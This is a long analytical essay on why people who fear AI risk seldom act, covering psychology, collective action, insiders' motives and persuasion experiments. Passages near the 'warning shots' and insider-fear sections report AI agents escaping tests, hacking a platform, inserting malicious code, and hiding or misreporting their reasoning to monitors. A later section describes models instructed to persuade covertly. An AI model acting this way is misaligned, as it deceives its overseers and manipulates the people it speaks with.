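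Construal level theory may never have supported the remedy. In *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) argue that, according to the theory, making something feel closer should change how people decide without making them more willing to act. In two experiments, they made climate change seem either near or far. When judging the risk and deciding which policies to support, participants relied more on their scepticism if climate change seemed far away and more on their fear if it seemed near. The expected effect of fear appeared when the researchers measured participants' fear, but not when they tried to induce it, so this finding is tentative. If it is right, making a danger feel closer helps mainly with people who are already frightened of it. Fear can also backfire, for example when people avoid thinking about death.

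Newell thinks campaigns would do better to make useful actions easier and cheaper and to show people that these actions make a difference. He also worries that talk of psychological distance could itself discourage people. Those who keep hearing that everyone else sees climate change as a future problem may ask why they should act now.

Climate change may be a poor guide to whether a campaign can make the danger from AI feel closer. If most people already feel that climate change is close, no campaign can make it feel much closer. AI has caused far less visible damage than floods and heatwaves have, so a campaign about it might have a larger effect.

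### Simulations and letters from the future

Two recent projects used AI to make a remote danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening in which the event begins to affect them. They then continue the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

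The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. About a third of them used the system to write about waiting fourteen months for a specialist because fewer doctors had been trained. In the second experiment, with 894 people, about a third wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread.

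| Subject | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Reading an expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile, and a gain of 0.90 to about the 82nd. So the system made both dangers feel a good deal closer, by almost the same amount, but it changed opinions much more about satellites than about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage, but they did not test this directly.

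Opinion about AI may be closer to the science-funding case. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a summer survey in which 76 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. A story that makes an AI disaster feel close might therefore leave many readers' views on policy unchanged.

Participants' comments point to two other problems. Some did not believe the stories. One found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Others focused on their own predicament and stopped thinking about policy. A person who imagines losing her job to an AI may want to retrain as a nurse but form no new opinion about how to regulate AI companies.

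Neither experiment measured behaviour. In the satellite study, participants said they were more willing to vote against a politician who proposed cuts to cybersecurity, but they said so minutes after finishing the story. In the petition experiment described earlier, about one in fourteen of the people who said they would sign actually did, which is a reason to discount such promises heavily.

Powdthavee and colleagues showed American parents of children aged 15 or under two versions of the year 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after weak ones. Some parents read a plain policy document. Others read letters from 2050 that an AI had written in the voice of either a stranger or their own child, using the child's real name. Each parent then got a 50-cent bonus and a chance to act by giving it to a charity that plants trees.

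The letters made parents feel more empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. The share of parents who donated was 3 or 4 percentage points higher with the letters than with the plain document, but this difference could be due to chance. A letter from a parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

This is weaker evidence against the distance explanation than it looks, because the letters did not make climate change feel closer. Parents who read them were about as likely as the others to say that climate change would mostly affect people they did not know, and about as unsure of its effects. The researchers also excluded anyone who had not read both versions of the future, leaving 659 parents in the document group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The parents who finished the letters may have been more patient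 or more interested than those who gave up.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. People were about 5 percentage points more likely to donate for each extra point of empathy, and the letters raised empathy by around 0.6 points. Even if empathy causes people to donate, the letters should have increased donations by only about 3 percentage points, which is roughly the increase observed. That might be worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing to send, but it would not close the gap between belief and action.

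The letters had the unwelcome effect of making the good future seem less likely, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A vivid account of a world that has dealt with climate change may remind readers how different their own world is.

Writing about a danger may persuade people more than reading about it. Powdthavee and colleagues mention a study in 63 countries in which writing letters to future generations was among the most effective ways to increase support for climate policy. Ashkinaze's participants also wrote their own stories. Perhaps people find a danger more convincing when they work out for themselves how it would affect them. But few people will ever write such a letter, and those who do probably already have some interest in the subject.

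### How soon people expect advanced AI

If distance in time explains why people ignore AI, most of them should think advanced AI is decades away. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), which asked 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to various developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | Later than that | Never |
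|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only about 5 percent gave that answer. Most said that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans. Among those who thought it would, about four in five expected it within twenty years and nearly half within ten. About two thirds of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it would come within twenty years. So the main division is between people who think these things will never happen and those who expect them fairly soon. A campaign to convince people that the date is closer would be aimed at the small group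 who expect them later.

The wording probably encouraged doubt. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about automating every occupation than when asked about outperforming humans at every task. The survey is two years old, and only a quarter of those invited took part.

Americans have given much earlier dates in surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent of 2,000 adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. According to the polling firm's own account, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents had first read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that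 many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. People who have just read these descriptions are likely to give an early date.

But other surveys have also found that Americans expect advanced AI soon. The median respondent in Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. Earlier surveys had similar results. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the typical non-expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2026 and an even chance by 2039. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report published in 2019, the public saw a 54 percent chance that machines would outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years.

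These dates are hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that only 37 percent expected AI to write software better than professionals even ten years from now. An AI that matches experts in most fields should be at least that good at programming. Respondents differed between the surveys, and so did the questions, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many people have no date in mind until a pollster asks for one. Someone who picks "two years" from a list may not have changed any plans because of it, and may pick a different answer next month.

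### Whether nearer dates lead to action

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond differently to a forecast about AI when its date is further away. In the experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast.

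In the experiment, which took place in March 2024, earlier dates generally did not increase concern about losing jobs or support for retraining programmes, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Under the hyperbolic formula above, people who read the earliest date should have been much more worried than people who read the latest, because in 2024 a loss in 2026 would have weighed about 67 and a loss in 2060 only 10. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change which policies they wanted.

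Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised people's worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found this date more believable than one two years away. If so, moving an event closer in time can make it seem less likely, and a campaigner who announces the earliest defensible date may lose as many people to disbelief as she gains through urgency.

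The experiment does not show how people would respond if they came to believe in an early date, because participants who read that AI could soon replace workers hardly changed their estimates of when that would happen. A paragraph in a survey is a weak influence compared with years of news or seeing a colleague lose her job. The experiment also measured opinions about employment, and someone unmoved by a forecast of job losses might react differently to a forecast of extinction.

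Events since then provide a rougher test, because forecasters have brought their dates forward and AI has improved a great deal. The share of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race rose from 37 percent in a March 2025 YouGov poll, cited by the Future of Life Institute, to 45 percent in a YouGov survey in spring 2026. Other opinions have barely moved. YouGov (2025) found in August that 32 percent expected AI's effects on society to be positive, and 31 percent did the following spring. Annenberg asked largely the same people the same questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42 to 39 percent. Both changes were within the margin of error.

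It is harder to say whether people have become more likely to act, because the petition experiment measured this only in late 2024. But if distance had been the main obstacle, an increase should be easy to see by now. About half of Americans tell pollsters that expert-level AI is two years away, yet in the polls described earlier only a small minority of voters made AI one of their top two issues. People who expect it that soon and still rank it below the price of groceries must have some other reason for doing so.

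Annenberg did find one large change, in opposition to new data centers in people's own area, which rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The share who were strongly opposed rose from 31 to 44 percent. A data center is close in time and place, since it already exists or has a planning application and stands a few miles away, and it may affect the neighbours' electricity bills. This is the best evidence for the distance explanation. But people also have an obvious way to object to a proposed data center, at a meeting of a local council that can reject it, and residents who attend have a reasonable chance of being heard. Annenberg recorded only people's opinions, so its figures cannot show whether nearness or the prospect of winning matters more.

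## Is it reasonable to do nothing when one person cannot change the outcome?

Doing nothing can make sense for each person even when it is bad for everyone. A resident who objects to a data center may be one of forty people at the council meeting. But someone who writes to her legislator about superintelligence is one of hundreds of millions of people with a stake in the outcome, and her letter will almost certainly change nothing. She may expect and dread a catastrophe and still decide to spend the evening on something else.

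### The collective action problem

Some benefits, such as clean air or avoiding extinction, go to everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people in a large group will leave this work to others, because one person's contribution is too small to notice and nobody can be excluded from the benefit. People are more likely to contribute if the group is small, if someone compels them, or if members get something extra, such as cheap insurance from a trade union.

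Suppose, hypothetically, that ten million people each campaign for a hundred hours, and that together they cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That makes a billion hours, so each hour cuts the chance by one in a trillion. Suppose also that an hour is worth $30 to one of these people, and that she values her own life at $10 million. If she counts only her own life, an hour of campaigning is worth

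$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = $0.00001

or a thousandth of a cent, so she should stay at home. Yet the campaign as a whole is a bargain for her. It is worth $10,000 to her (a tenth of a percent of $10 million), and her hundred hours cost $3,000. All ten million people do better if everyone campaigns than if nobody does, but each of them does better still by letting the others do it.

The answer changes if she cares about other people. If she values all eight billion lives at $10 million each, her hour is worth $80,000. Even if she cares about each stranger only a two-thousandth as much as she cares about herself, the hour is still worth about $40.

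However, the one-in-a-trillion figure is invented, and no campaigner could measure the real one. If the effect is ten thousand times smaller, the hour is worth only $8 even to someone who counts every life equally, and she should spend it on something else. If her campaign drives the research to a more reckless country and raises the risk by one in a trillion, she does $80,000 worth of damage. If she thinks her campaign is equally likely to help or do the same amount of harm, the hour is worth nothing. Two people with the same forecast and the same concern for humanity can therefore reach opposite decisions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

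Olson's theory fits the behaviour of AI companies well. There are few of them and each has billions of dollars at stake, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists. It fits the public's behaviour less well. A purely selfish person would never sign a petition or vote, but some people in the petition experiment signed, and many millions vote. The theory also does not easily explain why voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI was likely to cause extinction left it out of their top two issues, since leaving it out saved them no effort.

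### Taking other people's calm as evidence

People also look to one another to judge whether there is a problem. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then pumped smoke into the room. According to Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. When all three people in the room were real participants, five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, even though it became thick enough to make them cough.

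If each member of a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, the chance of all three doing nothing would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent. Nearly every group would then have reported the smoke, but only three of the eight did. In the groups that did nothing, students attributed the smoke to causes such as a leaking air conditioner, and none suggested a fire.

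Psychologists give two main explanations for such results. In pluralistic ignorance, people are privately worried but hide it to avoid looking foolish, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In diffusion of responsibility, people recognise the emergency but assume somebody else will deal with it. Pluralistic ignorance fits the smoke experiment better, since the students who stayed put seem to have persuaded themselves there was no fire.

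The bystander effect is weaker when the danger is obvious. A 2011 meta-analysis found that it was weaker in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of more than 200 public incidents in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in more than 90 percent of the time. Someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. But the danger from AI is harder to recognise than a street fight, and is more like smoke from an unknown source.

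Pluralistic ignorance can also last for years. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of classic psychology experiments rebuilt for testing AI, summarises surveys that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. Princeton undergraduates said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was, so as a group they overestimated how comfortable their peers were. In a survey about a ban on beer kegs, students who wrongly thought themselves out of step were less willing to act. Similarly, *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026, Vol. I* (Ishaq and Speiser, 2026) found that Americans underestimate how much other people care about climate change.

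Concern about AI is hard to see from outside. In the petition experiment, far more people said they would sign than did, so anyone who judged their concern by the signatures would have badly underestimated it. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a forum post, gives a fictional example of how this could happen among experts. Ada, a young researcher, is about to give a talk on AI risk, but two senior speakers sound so confident that she skips her slides about extinction. She doesn't know that one is protecting his career and the other is trying to talk himself out of his anxiety. She makes the same mistake that the students made about the smoke.

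This explanation suggests that telling people what others privately think would be an easy remedy. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites studies in which doing so quickly changed people's behaviour. But newspapers have reported for years that most Americans worry about AI, and this has not produced a mass movement. Perhaps seeing a neighbour protest is more persuasive than reading a percentage in a newspaper. People may also know that others are worried and do nothing for other reasons.

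### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that people waiting for a clear sign of AGI will wait too long. He pointed out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave the building when they hear an alarm. He concluded that an alarm's main function is to create common knowledge that there may be a fire. Everyone knows that the others know it too, so nobody will look foolish for walking out.

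He predicted that only a working AGI would have this effect, because people could always argue about the signs. He said leading researchers had told people they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI's intelligence impressed them in ways they could not explain. By then, he thought, AGI would be very close or already running.

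Even the people who make a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, and one answer was a robot putting away the dishes without breaking any.

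He offers a test for readers who think the date is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else shares their estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, their hesitation was about other people's opinions and had little to do with the date.

One commenter on the essay objected that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. If so, people could prepare for AI in the same way, by agreeing in advance on what to do when a particular event occurs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could choose that event in advance. He also thought that institutions that ignore a large, foreseeable danger are unlikely to become competent after a shock. He wrote that a country that lets people open bank accounts with a nine-digit number as the only password will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

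The events of 2026 are a partial test. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, a milestone that people agree means AGI is near, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Several warning shots occurred that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board and, during testing, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

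People responded to the summer's events in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests, according to Fortune (2026), and the United Nations human rights chief asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The companies were judging different models, but even specialists evidently disagreed about what the events required.

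So far, Yudkowsky has been right that the signs would remain arguable, but he was too pessimistic if he thought nobody would react to them. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack began a broader shift in how the laboratories think about safety, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product without waiting for everyone to agree. The effect outside the industry is harder to judge. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an earlier round of warnings hardly registered in the White House or Congress. The polls described earlier cannot show whether voters' priorities changed over the summer. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a better candidate for a fire alarm, because it concerns what AI can do, but it happened too recently for us to know whether people will come to agree about AGI.

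### Low efficacy and fatalism

A person can also do nothing because she thinks that she can't help, or that no one can. In the first section's example, a serious effort cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent. Someone with a low sense of efficacy may accept both figures but think she has nothing to add to the effort. A fatalist thinks the risk is 10 percent whatever anyone does.

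One way to tell a person with low efficacy from a fatalist is to ask each what would happen if ten million other people joined the campaign. The person with low efficacy might say that it could then succeed, and an organisation that offered her a useful job might recruit her. The fatalist would say that it would make no difference, and so would have no reason to join. Caring about eight billion people wouldn't give the fatalist a reason either, because the fatalist sees no chance of helping any of them.

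Research on AI has mostly studied related beliefs. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces human labour lost more trust in democracy, and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development, than those who read that it creates work. In LMU Munich's statement *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI "is not predetermined" and that they can shape it through democratic choices.

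That advice assumes fatalism caused the drop, which the experiments do not establish. Readers may have concluded that AI was unstoppable, or that politicians had let them down. The gloomy message also may not explain the whole drop, since the hopeful one may have made people more willing to take part.

The results also fit poorly with the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a pessimistic statement about jobs did not significantly discourage people from signing. This may be because the politician in it also promised to protect workers. Readers who learn about a threat and a policy against it together have less reason for fatalism than those who learn only about the threat.

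Explanations of inaction might themselves make people fatalistic. *Wired to fail?*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment on the effects of the popular idea that evolution left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats such as climate change. Participants read a text promoting that idea, a text about successful climate campaigns, or something unrelated. The researchers then measure fatalism and belief in collective efficacy. The abstract reports no results. If the idea does discourage people, anyone who writes about the belief–action gap should avoid making it sound inevitable.

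### Why worried insiders keep building

Feelings of powerlessness are harder to understand in the people who build AI. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one company's work adds a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that two thousand researchers are equally responsible, so each adds five in a million. A researcher who counts only her own life would value that risk at $50, far less than her salary, but if she counts everyone's lives, the figure is $400 billion.

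Her resignation would be worth $400 million even if the company hired a replacement who did 99.9 percent of the same damage. For someone who cares about humanity, then, being replaceable justifies staying only if the replacement would do almost exactly the same damage, or if she makes the company safer by staying. The second condition is plausible, since a careless researcher may replace a careful one who leaves.

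Some evidence suggests that companies, at least, are replaceable. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, after Anthropic refused the department's terms. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The department still had AI after Anthropic's refusal, but from a different supplier. However, selling a finished model is easier than inventing a better one, so the case is weak evidence about whether a researcher with rare skills is replaceable.

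The companies and their staff also point to competition. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He adds that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* quotes a similar statement from Anthropic, which expects hard safety decisions to be made under competitive and geopolitical pressure as long as there is no global coordination.

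AI companies face Olson's problem too, though there are only a handful of them rather than ten million citizens. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. An employee can therefore consistently keep building AI while supporting a limit on everyone, as many signers of the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" did.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this kind of explanation contains some truth but is overdone, and that several ordinary human failings matter more. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they illustrate the explanation with a quote from Elon Musk, who once called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. Musk said he had realised that it was happening with or without him, and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant".

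One reason people may not act is that they get used to risk. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, at least ten thousand times the engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's. The anaesthetists had plenty of information, but their record looked good compared with surgeons', so they treated each death as bad luck. Simple monitoring standards later brought the rate down.

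Another reason is optimism, which is common in people who start companies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI executives tend to become enamored of some grand idea that is supposed to make the safety problem easy. They also suspect that many of these people do not fully believe their own warnings. Before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in that remark, and doubt that anyone who pictured the deaths of his friends could make it. Finally, they think that people who truly understood the danger did not start AI companies, so the industry's leaders are those who convinced themselves that it would be all right.

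Some people are convinced that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, so they treat optimism about safety as a mistake. They admit that they are guessing about their opponents' minds. An executive could sincerely believe that his company would bring a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that its most likely rival would bring 20 percent. He may be wrong about both figures, but he has a reason to continue even if he is neither greedy nor deceiving himself. If the rival's executives believe the reverse, both companies will race.

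By late 2026, fear had spread widely among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described many employees who no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These models had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

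Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, and employees at more than one company called their executives out of touch with the danger. But Marks said that more senior colleagues were more concerned. Both accounts can be true if the most worried senior people are scientists who don't have the final say. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

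People who talk to a reporter about their fears are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the report cannot show how common the fear is. But it weakens the suggestion that insiders don't really believe in the danger. These employees had seen the models misbehave, unlike people repeating an exciting story at a conference in 2015. Disagreement over the remedy is a better explanation for their behavior, along with salaries, loyalty, and the hope of doing more good inside the company than outside it.

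### When doing nothing is sound

People outside the laboratories have more excuses for doing nothing, and some of them are good. The forecast may be wrong, as earlier predictions of AGI were, including Good's date of 1978. But doubt alone does not justify doing nothing. If our campaigner thinks there is only a 1% chance that the danger is real and that her hour has the effect described above, the hour is still worth $800 to her, counting the benefit to everyone.

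But she would be right to distrust that calculation. By the same arithmetic, she should give $30 to any stranger who offers a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity, since that would be worth $80. Nobody can live this way, because anyone can invent a large enough catastrophe and a small enough chance of preventing it. A sensible person may refuse to act on tiny probabilities unless some evidence supports them, such as similar campaigns that worked.

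A retired teacher who has no idea how to influence AI may also have nothing useful to do, as was true of Yudkowsky's early followers. But having really looked and found nothing is different from having put off looking. In 2017 Yudkowsky advised researchers to spend two hours honestly trying to think of something before deciding that nothing could be done. While raising money for the institute, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. So he told students who meant to give once they were rich to begin with about five dollars every three months, so they wouldn't get into the habit of saying "later".

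Leaving the work to better-qualified people is often sensible too. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help a victim when they could see someone more competent nearby. If a nurse is already helping the patient, an untrained passer-by should probably keep out of the way. But this reasoning fails if the nurse is also waiting for someone else to act. Many people leave AI to Congress and the laboratories, but senior congressional staff expect voters to care about other things, and some of the experts at the laboratories are asking governments to step in.

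Finally, action can make things worse. Yudkowsky's movement set out to make superintelligence safe, but it also helped DeepMind find its first investors. A clumsy campaign could also make people less willing to act, as two of the three political statements in the petition experiment did. The risk of doing harm is a strong reason not to rush into building something or backing an untested law, but a weaker reason to avoid small steps that are easy to undo, like asking a candidate what she thinks about AI.

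These excuses are better for some people than for others. A bus driver who has looked for a way to help and found none has a good case for getting on with his life. A congressional aide who drafts technology bills has a much weaker one, because an hour of his effort could easily have a million times the effect of an hour of the driver's. A researcher who could delay a dangerous model by refusing to work on it has the weakest case, unless she has good evidence that her presence makes the model safer.

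## Does informing or frightening people lead them to act?

Campaigners who want more people to act on AI usually tell them more about the danger or try to frighten them. Both can change people's opinions, but most experiments end with a questionnaire, so it is harder to tell whether people then act.

Two large experiments did measure whether people acted after AI tried to persuade them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with AI models, most of which tried to get them to sign a petition.

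### Conversations that end in a signature

Each participant exchanged messages with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude for about seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for one of eight real petitions without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. About a fifth of the participants, the control group, instead discussed something neutral with it, such as recycling or antibiotics. Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign. Signing meant going to a separate website, giving a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Only people who completed the whole process counted as having signed.

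The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The first experiment also measured other actions. People who had talked with the persuasive AI gave about eight pence more of their bonus pay to the organisation, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch the money to another charity. The AI was evidently less effective at getting people to do something tedious than something quick. When people could click a screen up to a hundred times to earn the organisation three pence a click, those who had talked with the AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and even that difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

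The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. None was about the dangers of advanced AI, and the closest was one against facial recognition. The effect on signing was fairly similar across causes, which is some reason to expect a similar effect for a petition on AI.

The second experiment compared eight ways for an AI to persuade people to sign petitions, including one that asked the governments of the United Kingdom to protect trees. Under "emotional activation", the AI tried to arouse empathy and outrage, which for the tree petition might mean describing the felling of an ancient wood. Under "implementation intentions", it helped people plan when, where and how they would sign. Under "identity labelling", it encouraged them to see themselves as people who act on their values. Under "commitment escalation", it began with something easy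 to agree to, such as a liking for woodland, and worked up to a promise to sign. Under "anticipated regret", it asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. In two other strategies, it gave people information, either facts and expert findings about the issue or evidence that individual actions produce results. The last strategy, "mega", let the AI choose freely among the other seven.

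All eight strategies increased petition signing. The mega strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and escalating commitment at 20.6. Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best ways to change people's opinions of the petition. The result for planning fits an ordinary explanation of inaction, that many people mean to act but never settle on a time.

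### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuading people from mobilising those who already agree, and the two may need different messages. Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the fifteen combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

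The correlation of 0.18 is weak evidence that opinions have nothing to do with signing. With only eight strategies, a standard calculation shows that it is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for a change in opinion to predict. The results do show that a researcher who measures only opinions could easily pick the wrong message.

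The evidence about information is stronger. Participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation, and opinions moved more in the conditions with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. Signing did not follow this pattern, and both of its correlations were slightly negative. The fact-based conversations still raised signing by 16 points, a few points less than those that used a plan or a promise.

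The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who had, meaning they had rated it above 5 on a seven-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating, but the result makes sense. Someone who thinks pig farming is fine may come to oppose the petition less strongly and still have no reason to sign. Someone who already dislikes pig farming can hardly agree much more, but may sign when asked.

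If the same is true of AI, many warnings are no longer needed to persuade people. Most Americans already want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Another article on why AI is dangerous might persuade some of the rest, but most of its readers would already agree and would need to be asked to do something specific. Timing may also matter, since Hackenburg's participants could sign soon after the conversation, while those in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues had to wait for the link.

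A campaign could not expect to match these results. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, which gave people who would otherwise have closed the window a reason to keep talking. Suppose one in a hundred people who saw an invitation agreed to a seven-minute conversation. A campaign would have to reach about 500 people for each extra signature. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique. They also point out that signing a petition takes little effort, and that a more demanding action might be harder to influence. An organisation that used a chatbot to persuade people without telling them might also lose their trust when they found out.

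### Which harms move people

AI could do many kinds of harm, and a campaign has to decide which to mention first. Researchers call this choice a frame. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested frames on 1,063 Americans. They wrote eighteen short messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

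They used a method called best–worst scaling, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Every question showed four of the eighteen messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling. People who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to all of them, but here they had to favour some over others. Each message came up about 3,500 times in all. The simplest way to score one is

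score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

so a message that 1,200 respondents' answers put first and 500 put last would score about +0.2, while one chosen equally often as best and worst would score zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The theme ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

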